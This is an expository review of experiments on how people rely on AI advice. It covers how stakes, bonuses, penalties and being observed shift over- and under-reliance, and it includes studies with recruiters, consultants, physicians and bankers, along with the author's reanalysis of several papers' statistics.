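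Another possible cause is disagreement. On two decisions, the group that always received advice was told to switch to a good option the AI had picked, even if the participant's own choice was already good. The team found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with only 115 experts, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The rise in acceptance was useful, since experts who had experienced gaps in the advice also ended with a good option more often.

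*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better and gain accuracy when the person was. This pattern would appear if people overruled good advice too often, or if they overruled advice at about the right rate but on the wrong occasions, as in the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues measured. The averages can't distinguish between these two explanations.

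### Planted errors and real error rates

Researchers mostly choose the share of wrong advice in these experiments themselves. It was about half in the work of Shaw and Nave, a little over a quarter in that of Buçinca and colleagues, and zero in that of Wolczynski and colleagues. Researchers need plenty of errors to measure how often people accept them, but the share they choose strongly affects which failure looks more important.

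If the AI in the first puzzle study had been right 95% of the time and people had treated it the same way, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles. That compares with 46% working alone and 95% if they had always asked the AI and followed its advice. Of the 31% they missed, bad advice would explain at most 3 or 4 percentage points, while about 24 points would come from puzzles where the AI was right but they didn't ask it. The same behaviour that looks like over-reliance when the AI gives bad advice would then look more like under-use.

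However, people would probably check a better AI's advice less. In the early automation experiments, people missed failures more often when failures were rare or followed no visible pattern, and as advice improves, each check is also less likely to find an error. Errors are much more common in the laboratory experiment than they would be with a better AI, so a figure such as 80% may understate how often people accept an error when errors are rare.

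This kind of change is hard to see in short sessions. Seven puzzles or eight financial decisions take less time than Skitka's flights did and give people little chance to build up trust or fatigue. The self-rated experts began to ignore good advice within eight decisions, so behaviour can shift quickly, but a single session can't show how people would behave after months of use.

A more basic difficulty is that the stakes were low. In two of the three puzzle studies, participants earned nothing extra for a right answer. Under the acceptance condition, someone with almost nothing at stake should take nearly any answer that saves her effort. The fact-checkers, who had 35 cents at stake on each statement, spent an average of 47 seconds per statement and looked at outside sources for nearly two thirds of them. But the tasks differ in too many ways to conclude that the money caused this effort.

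AI systems have also improved since most of these experiments. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker and people behaved as they had in 2024. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though a far smaller one than before. It would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

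## Experiments that change the gains and losses

According to the acceptance condition, people should give up less accuracy to save effort when they have more to gain or lose. Someone who is a better judge than the AI should therefore rely on it less as the stakes rise. Most laboratory experiments can't test this, because everyone in them has about the same few cents at stake. Several teams have varied the payment for right answers, the penalty for wrong ones, or who sees how people decided.

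### Charging people for wrong answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The team chose details that people rarely write about so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent its answers, and it was almost always wrong. The five experiments, published in July 2026, had 3,132 participants in total.

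In the first two experiments, participants gained or lost nothing by their answers. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the other three (Studies 2 to 4), half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 2 also asked people how confident they were. Study 3 dropped the confidence question, in case it encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payments before every question. In Study 4, the AI's advice appeared automatically.

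| Study and payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI | Requests for advice, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, none | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% | 5.44 |
| Study 2, ±10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% | 4.93 |
| Study 3, none | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% | 5.27 |
| Study 3, ±10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 4.53 |
| Study 4, none | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% | automatic |
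| Study 4, ±10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% | automatic |

The money made people rely on the AI less. In Study 3 they asked for advice less often and got more answers right. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, yet the share of right answers doubled, so the money must also have made them overrule advice they had seen. The money made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI in either study, so it did not simply help everyone remember the films better. Some people who doubted the AI may have looked the answer up elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

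But putting money at stake had a small effect compared with the AI. Two of the 18 recorded replies that participants could see, a green turtle and a white football shirt, overlap with answers that the researchers accepted. Copying every reply would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the shirt. People with AI and no money at stake scored 7% to 11%, about what they would have got by copying. People with AI and money at stake did better, but still much worse than people who had no AI.

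### When an answer is worth the risk

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns an average of

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10 \text{ cents}.$$

Declining earns nothing, so answering pays only if $p$, the chance of being right, is above 50%. With a reward of γ and a penalty of β, the break-even point is β/(γ + β). In Study 3, when money was at stake, people without AI were right on 27% of the questions, wrong on 32%, and declined the rest. People with AI were right on 16% and wrong on 76%. Over six questions, those without AI lost about 3 cents on average and those with AI lost about 36 cents, though either group could have avoided a loss by declining all six.

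People who answer at such bad odds may care too little about the money or may misjudge the odds. The confidence ratings in Study 2 point mainly to misjudgement. Participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they meant a 73.5% chance of being right, they expected to gain 4.7 cents per answer, and answering was the sensible choice. But only about 18% of the answers they gave were right, which meant an average loss of 6.5 cents per answer.

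People without AI either weighed the payoffs badly or enjoyed guessing. With money at stake, they answered 79% of the questions, though their average confidence was 37.7. Even if they had no confidence on the questions they declined, they must have thought some of the answers they gave were less than 50% likely to be right.

Larger payments can't correct a mistaken belief by themselves. Someone who thinks the AI's answer has a 73.5% chance of being right should give that answer for 10 cents or for 10,000 dollars, since the possible gain and loss grow together. Under the acceptance condition, too, a person who believes the AI is more accurate than she is will accept its advice at any stakes. High stakes do give her a reason to check that belief. Shaw and Nave's bonus group also got feedback after each puzzle, but the film participants got none, so they had no easy way to discover how bad the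 advice was.

The participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI. The team argues that the participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but I don't think this follows. When the team put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed to name the car in one film but were often right about the others. Someone who uses such systems regularly has some reason to expect a right answer about a film. Guo and colleagues judge people by the information they had, and by that standard much of the participants' acceptance of wrong advice may not have been over-reliance. Still, people without AI got more than a quarter of the questions right, so some of those with AI must have lost out by dropping right answers of their own or never trying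 to find them.

The payment rule is also less clear than the 50% calculation suggests. The paper doesn't specify whether losses came out of the £0.30 base payment, which was less than the 60 cents a participant could lose. If nobody's bonus could fall below zero, anyone already behind had nothing to lose by answering. This might explain why people declined so rarely overall, but it can't easily explain the large difference between people with and without AI, because both groups had the same payment rule.

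Before running the three studies, the researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined, but they did not find this in any of them. In Study 3, having money at stake raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people with AI evidently became more cautious, but people with AI had almost never declined when no money was at stake.

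### A bonus for independent work

An employer can pay for the effort itself instead of raising the stakes. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for each right answer that a person reaches without accepting the AI's advice. Her expected payoff from solving the problem becomes

$$P_H(\gamma - \lambda + \theta) + (1-P_H)(-\beta-\lambda) = P_H(\gamma+\beta) - \beta - \lambda + \theta P_H.$$

The payoff from accepting is unchanged, so she accepts when

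$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

The fraction disappears when $\theta P_H = \lambda$, which gives

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{P_H}.$$

The bonus has to be larger than the points the doctor loses in effort, because she collects it only when she is right. If she is right 85% of the time and loses 4 points in effort, the bonus has to be 4/0.85, or about 4.7 points. With that bonus, she accepts advice exactly when the AI is at least as accurate as she is, whatever the stakes.

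If the hospital sets the bonus at 10 points instead of 4.7, her threshold rises to 0.85 + 4.5/40 = 0.96, and she will read scans herself even when the advice is 95% accurate. The right bonus is difficult to set because effort and accuracy are hard to observe. The formula also assumes that people who claim to have solved a problem themselves did so, but someone who enters the AI's answer as her own gets the bonus without doing the work.

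Holstein and colleagues tested two versions of the bonus on 180 people, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and its confidence level. They could accept the label or choose their own on a second screen that hid the advice. The researchers selected the photographs so that people usually did better than the AI on ten, worse on ten, and about equally well on the other ten.

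The baseline group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The second group earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had solved the image themselves. The third group's bonus was 6 pence, but it applied only to images on which the AI's confidence was below 50%. Every group could earn at most £1.80.

The researchers set the flat bonus by comparing two extreme strategies. They assumed that solving an image took 20 seconds and that people and the AI were each right half the time. A person who solved every image themselves would finish 15 and get 7.5 right, while one who accepted every AI answer would finish all 30 and get 15 right. At 6 pence per correct answer, the first person would earn 45 pence and the second 90 pence. With the flat bonus, both would earn 45 pence.

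| | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| … where the AI was better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| … where people were better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| … where the AI was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| … where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

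Both bonuses sharply reduced acceptance, with the largest drops on the images where accepting was the better choice. The baseline group already accepted few labels on the images where people were better than the AI, so there was little over-reliance to remove.

The flat bonus was also probably too large. People in that group chose to solve most of the images and still finished about 27 in five minutes, roughly one every 11 seconds. If solving an image took much less than the assumed 20 seconds, people needed much less compensation for doing it.

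Some participants took the bonus without doing the work. They chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's label at a rate of 45% with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% in the baseline group. One participant wrote that they did this "in order to receive the bonus" even if the AI was right. This helps to explain how accuracy could rise on the images where the AI was better while acceptance fell. Holstein and colleagues count reliance by which option people chose, so part of the drop from 50.5% to 13% came from people who chose to solve the image but still used the AI's answer. Not everyone who gave the AI's label was copying it. Another participant described claiming the bonus when they were fairly sure of the image and the AI agreed.

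### Did the bonus improve accuracy?

Holstein and colleagues report that the flat bonus reduced accuracy and the targeted bonus improved it, both with very high statistical significance. The differences are about one percentage point in each direction, and 60 people per group can't establish differences that small. The effect size $d$ is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread between people. For two groups of $n$ people, the usual test statistic is

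$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

With an effect size of $d$ = 0.087 for the targeted bonus and 60 people per group, $t$ should be about 0.5. Researchers usually look for a $t$ of about 2 or more before they rule out chance. The paper reports a $t$ of 5.04, which would take about 6,700 people per group at that effect size.

The discrepancy probably comes from how the analysis weights participants. It weights each person by the number of images she completed divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is her accuracy. Someone who gets 64% of 25 images right has a weight of about 109, so 60 such people have a combined weight of about 6,500. Treating that total as the number of participants would give roughly the reported result.

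The fall in acceptance is still statistically significant after this correction. Its effect sizes of −1.59 and −1.34 give $t$ values of about −9 and −7 with 60 people per group. The accuracy results are no longer significant, including the gain of seven percentage points on the images where people were better, which Holstein and colleagues treat as their most important finding. The $t$ value for that gain falls from 9.7 to about 1.4.

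The weights also distort the averages. For acceptance, $p$ is the share of labels a person accepted, so people who accept almost none or almost all of the AI's labels count the most. A simple average across the three kinds of image gives acceptance rates of about 48%, 21% and 33%, so the targeted bonus reduced reliance by much less than in the headline figures. Accuracy, averaged the same way, is 64.2% in the baseline group, 64.1% with the flat bonus and 68.1% with the targeted one. A four-point gain would be useful, but it would be hard to tell from chance in groups of this size.

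A more accurate group isn't always more productive. People with the targeted bonus reported a higher mental load and finished fewer images. Multiplying the images completed by the reported accuracy gives about 16.3 right answers per person in the baseline group, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. An employer with a long queue of easy cases might reasonably prefer the baseline. If wrong answers did serious harm, the targeted bonus would look better, provided the gain in accuracy is real.

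### Taking a bonus away

Because of loss aversion, taking money away might affect reliance more than offering it. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) promised crowd workers a bonus that would shrink with each wrong answer. The workers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction for each, and could then change their answer. An error would take 80 cents from a $2 bonus on eight of the reviews, and 10 cents from a $1 bonus on the other eight. A comparison group expected fixed pay.

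When more money was at stake, people switched from a wrong answer to right advice slightly more often than people on fixed pay did. They were no better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, and they were slightly worse at it on the reviews with less at stake. According to the paper's abstract, people reject wrong advice more often when stakes are higher, but this is true only in comparison with the low-stakes reviews, because people on fixed pay rejected it just as often.

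These effects are tiny, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the two groups). With the 85 people in the analysis, a difference that small between people would normally be impossible to tell from chance. The reducible bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy, which was 48% on fixed pay and 49% with the bonus.

A likely reason is that participants could not do the task. Their score of 49% is about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a genuine one also can't tell which of the AI's predictions to doubt, so caring more can change how often she switches but can't help her switch at the right times. Three errors were also enough to use up the larger bonus, and someone guessing on eight reviews makes at least three errors about 86% of the time.

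Haduong and Smith ran a second experiment with 76 other people, in which the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction. When little was at stake, people whose bonus could be reduced again kept right answers less often than those on fixed pay, and accuracy again did not change. The highlights may have made matters worse by seeming expert, since some marked words as uninformative as "is". The researchers rejected about 75% of all submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks, so the people who remained were probably more careful than crowd workers in general.

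### Being answerable and being seen

People can also lose standing with others. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made people accountable for their accuracy, and those people followed fewer wrong prompts. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their own results with that experiment. If it resembled Skitka's team's earlier flight task, people could catch a wrong prompt by looking at the instruments. The film questions and hotel reviews offered nothing comparable on the screen, which may be why money had less effect there.

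Accountability can also give a person a share of someone else's loss. In the experiments with payments, participants risked only their own money, so we can learn little from them about how much weight a doctor gives to her patient's losses. If she has to explain her errors to the patient or to a colleague, her own stakes move closer to the full stakes, which include the patient's.

Being observed can do harm if the observer looks at the wrong thing. In the preliminary paper *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested whether people avoid AI advice because of how using it looks. He asked 220 people to identify 50 blurred images. They answered first, then saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. Everyone then joined a short video call to find out whether they had won $5, which depended only on whether they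 had been right in one randomly chosen round. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

Those who expected the review switched in about 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44% in the other group, and their final accuracy was lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. Their first answers were no more accurate and took no longer, so they had not made up for using less advice by trying harder. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected the review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group.

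The 2.7-point loss in accuracy that Almog found is close to what the quality of the advice would lead us to expect. The AI was right about 38 percentage points more often than people's first answers. All of that advantage came from the 55% of rounds in which the two disagreed, so in those rounds the AI was ahead by about 69 points. Ignoring it in an extra 4.5% of all rounds should therefore reduce accuracy by about three points. This was under-reliance, and the participants lost money by it. Almog also reports that the effect appeared mainly among people who were not white, but that analysis was exploratory and the groups were small.

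Workers who worry that using an AI makes them look lazy or unskilled have a reason to follow it too rarely. Mock jurors, however, blame physicians who overrule an AI, and a worker who expects such blame has a reason to follow the system too often. Both pressures could exist in the same hospital. An employer can avoid adding to either by holding staff responsible for the accuracy of their decisions. Publishing how often each person agrees with the AI may change behaviour without improving decisions.

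### Choosing between an AI and a human helper

In all the experiments so far, the alternative to the AI was the participant's own judgement. *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance*, an article in *Management Science*, reports several studies in which people could hand a decision to either an AI or another person. When participants gained money for good performance, they strongly preferred the human assistant, even if they had seen the AI do better. When they stood to lose money for poor performance, they chose the two at similar rates. The result held for simpler and more complex tasks and for different amounts of money.

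So the threat of a loss increased AI use here, while Marcoccia and colleagues' penalties reduced it. Part of the reason is effort. Handing a decision to a human assistant is as easy as handing it to an AI, so there is no work to save by choosing the AI. What may matter instead is that a person dislikes using the AI. Let $a$ be the strength of that dislike in points, and let $P_D$ be the probability that the human assistant is right. By the same reasoning as in the acceptance condition, she chooses the AI when

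$$P_{AI} \ge P_D + \frac{a}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

The last term has the opposite sign from the effort term. Effort makes her use the AI too much when the alternative is to do the work herself, while dislike of the AI makes her use it too little when the alternative is another person. Higher stakes reduce both errors and should move her towards whichever option she thinks is more accurate. If losses feel larger than gains, threatening a loss should work like raising the stakes.

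An experiment in Germany found the reverse. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) had 200 students do a tedious coding task and then choose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make an investment decision for them. Half earned 5 euros for the task, received in cash, and could lose 3 of them. The other half earned 2 euros and could gain 3 more, so everyone would end up with either 2 or 5 euros. The students knew that the algorithm had a 70% chance of the better outcome and the human expert a 60% chance. Choosing the algorithm was therefore worth 30 cents more on average. Among the students who could lose money, 23% chose the human expert, compared with 9% of those who could gain it.

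Ordinary loss aversion can't explain this. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, the algorithm's advantage feels like 60 cents instead of 30, so the students should have chosen it more often, as Bizer and colleagues had predicted. They now suggest that people become more averse to algorithms when the consequences seem more serious, which two earlier experiments by Filiz and colleagues had also found. In the formula, $a$ would have to grow faster than the stakes. A student might accept that an algorithm has better odds and still feel worse about letting it lose money she had just earned.

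Differences in what people knew may also help explain why the two results differ. Bizer and colleagues stated the exact odds, and very few students avoided the algorithm when they could only gain, so the threat of a loss could hardly reduce avoidance further. The participants in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* had seen the AI do better but still began with a strong preference for the human. In both studies, the threat of a loss moved choices closer to an even split, which could happen if it made some people choose more haphazardly. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* instead attributes its result to greater awareness of the situation, but fully aware participants should have chosen the better AI more often than the human, and they chose the two about equally.

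What people know about the AI also affects the results of experiments without a human helper. Almog's participants knew the AI was right 85% of the time and could have scored 85% by always taking its advice, so anything that made them use it less was likely to lower their scores. The film participants had no record to judge by and thought a very poor source was probably right. Telling them how often it had been wrong on similar questions might have done more to make them decline than raising the penalty from 10 cents to a dollar did.

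## Experiments with professionals on realistic work

In Haduong and Smith's study, people couldn't tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, so higher stakes didn't help them use the AI's advice well. Professionals should more easily spot bad advice in their own field, but they may also be quicker to overrule good advice. Several teams have tested recruiters, consultants, doctors and bankers on tasks that resemble their ordinary work.

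### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua tested his model, in which a recruiter works only when in doubt, on 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through a freelancing platform for an hour at their usual rates, which averaged about $40, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter screened 44 applicants for a software job and had to select those whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters had to click a button to read a section of an application, such as education, which let him record how much they looked up.

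He randomly gave each recruiter one of three AI systems or none. One system was 75% accurate, one was 85% accurate, and one always gave the right answer. The instructions stated how accurate each system was. Recruiters judged the first four applicants alone and the next eight with their assigned system, if they had one. After each of these 12 decisions, they learned whether they had been right. The results below come from the other 32 applicants, for whom recruiters got no feedback, and from the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

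| Advice | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | Seconds per applicant | Clicks per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

(The figures for accuracy, time and clicks with AI add the estimated effect of each system to the average without AI.)

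Recruiters with the 75% system did slightly better than those with the 85% system. They made the right decision one percentage point more often, a gap that chance alone would match or exceed about half the time (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on the confidence-weighted score (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusted for). That score gives 6 to 10 points for a right decision and 1 to 5 for a wrong one, with people who say they are extremely confident getting 10 if they are right and 1 if they are wrong.

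A recruiter who is right three quarters of the time can raise this score without deciding any better, by reporting more confidence in every decision. If recruiters were equally confident in their right and wrong decisions, the extra right decisions would explain only about a third of the gap in scores between the two groups, and slightly higher confidence would explain the rest. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the better system led to worse hiring decisions.

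The result for time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each applicant than recruiters with the 85% system or no AI. They didn't click significantly more often, so they may have used the time to weigh the recommendation against what they had read. The experiment found that weaker advice made people work longer, but it provides no clear evidence of disengagement, because recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long as those with no AI.

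In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters with no useful advice are the most accurate, because their effort always gives the right answer. But the real recruiters without AI were the least accurate group and were right only 72% of the time.

Recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly more right decisions than those with no AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Their advantage was 1.9 percentage points in the first half of the main task and 2.5 in the second. Some retellings overstate these results. Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI and did not improve over time.

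### Comparing recruiters with the AI alone

Collins compares the recruiters' decisions with what the AI would have achieved alone. Recruiters with the 75% accurate system did about as well as the system would have. Those with the 85% accurate system scored more than ten points below it, and those with the perfect system scored about 15 points below it. Recruiters with the 85% accurate system would have done better by accepting every recommendation without paying attention. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

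The rate at which recruiters followed the 85% system supports him. If they followed it for 74% of applicants and were also right about 74%, they must have accepted wrong advice for about 7 applicants in 100 and rejected right advice for about 18. Most of their errors with this system therefore came from under-reliance, as did all of their errors with the perfect system.

By the same calculation, two people who are each right about 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 63% of cases. The recruiters reportedly followed the 75% system only 53% of the time, which is less than we would expect if they had never seen its advice. They may have been very good at spotting its mistakes, but people who are right 72% of the time on their own would have to reject nearly all its wrong recommendations to produce these figures. Dell'Acqua doesn't discuss this, so the 53% may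 not reliably measure how they used the advice.

Collins's conclusion is most convincing when an employer has one measurable goal and good data about it. Software engineers had developed the 75% and 85% systems from the same survey that supplied the applicants. An employer usually wants more than mathematical ability, and real applicants can rewrite their CVs to get past an algorithm. In those cases a recruiter might notice things that the system misses, but the experiment gave recruiters little chance to do that.

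Collins also doubts the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the better system as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". He suspects this wording mattered more than the difference between 75% and 85%. If so, an employer could install the better system and describe it more modestly.

### Consultants facing a task the AI did badly

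Most professionals don't know how accurate their AI system is on a particular task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (*Organization Science*, 2026), researchers tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group with the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what an AI can do, so two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may lie on opposite sides of it.

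About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They answered up to 18 questions, which included writing a press release and dividing customers into groups. The other half used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had refined this task until GPT-4 would struggle with it without careful human guidance. In each half, some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with an introduction to using it effectively.

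| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe task** | | | |
| Quality of answers (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand task** | | | |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 saved time on both tasks. They produced better work on the shoe task but were 14 to 24 percentage points less likely to be right on the brand task. A consultant who had just done something like the shoe task would have had good reason to expect useful advice about the brands, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that she was careless, though reading the interview notes closely would have helped her.

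The firm also told supervisors which consultants were in the top 20%, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counts towards the annual bonus. These incentives didn't prevent the errors, and the introduction to GPT-4 didn't help either. The group that received it did worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The errors would also have been hard for a client to catch. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was. Adjusted for differences between the consultants, wrong recommendations from people with GPT-4 scored about 6.8 to 7.1, while right recommendations from people without it averaged about 6.0. A manager who judges advice by how well it is argued could easily prefer the wrong recommendation, and the client would then suffer most of the harm.

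The researchers picked the brand task because GPT-4 did badly on it, so the results don't show how often consultants run into such tasks. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current systems might well choose the right brand. Better systems do more tasks well, but consultants would still have to work out which tasks those are.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Doctors can follow wrong advice even after training in how to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got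 recommendations without errors, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians with error-free advice gave the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. The difference was 18.3 points after statistical adjustment. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If errors in the other cases did not affect physicians' answers in these three, the group with flawed advice would still have been right in 54% to 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

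The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. It also had no group without the training, which may have prevented some errors, though clearly not all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than they were at baseline.

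Explanations may not prevent over-reliance on AI advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

A dermatology study found that doctors' own checks of an AI's sources could mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. The AI system, CORA, searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and used the language model Llama-4 Scout to write its answers.

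When CORA was wrong, physicians who had begun with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Looking at the sources was still sensible, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The check failed in the few cases where a wrong answer appeared to have support. These figures don't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind, because physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

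### Doctors with right advice

The same physicians lost more by rejecting good advice. They were right on 70.8% of questions alone and 82.6% with CORA, but the counts that Chanda and colleagues give imply that CORA itself was right on 87.5%. The 736 pairs of first and final answers include two kinds of disagreement in which only one side was right:

| First answer | CORA | Number of cases | Physician ended with the right answer | Physician ended with a wrong answer |
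|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |

Physicians got 61 answers wrong by rejecting CORA's correct advice and 17 wrong by giving up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one. The design may have made over-reliance less likely, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice.

In other trials, doctors have had a capable language model available and gained little from it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional-resources group. Physicians with the model spent 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for the others,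 a difference that could be due to chance. They did not clearly disengage, but they got little of the benefit the model could have provided. Some may have rejected good answers, and others may never have asked the questions that would have produced them.

Later trials found larger benefits. In one, described in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In another, from 2026, AI helped doctors whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion.

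The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI whose prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 477 readings (9.1%), the pathologist was wrong without the AI and right with it. Even if the pathologists had accepted every wrong prediction, they would have avoided far more errors by using the AI than they made by trusting it. They were right both with and without the AI in another 4,327 readings. If the remaining 460 all ended in a wrong diagnosis, the AI had shown the pathologist the right diagnosis in at least 340 of them.

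In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, by contrast, half the cases in one group came with planted errors, so we can't tell from it whether a hospital would have more or fewer errors after introducing the AI.

### Bankers with the final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement in which a person approves AI advice before it reaches a customer. In September 2021, 27 bankers at a large German savings bank each assessed ten personal loans as possible investments. They first made a recommendation alone, then saw the AI's rating of the borrower's default risk, and then made a final recommendation. They did not see whether the AI recommended investing, so they couldn't copy its answer. They earned €10 for each correct recommendation out of two drawn at random, one initial and one final.

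The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70% of the time. They were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. But with only 27 bankers, the result is compatible with anything from about eight points worse to two points better.

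A loss of three points is also small because it averages over all the recommendations, including the 70% on which the banker and the AI agreed. For the 30% that the bankers changed, it implies that they were right about 45% of the time and the AI about 55%.

The bankers' involvement still helped the customers. The researchers gave some of the bank's customers money to invest in ten of the loans, and randomly varied whether the advice came from the AI alone or from a banker working with it. Both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially on risky loans, and ended up with more money as a result. They followed the joint advice about as closely when the researchers called it the banker's and didn't mention the AI.

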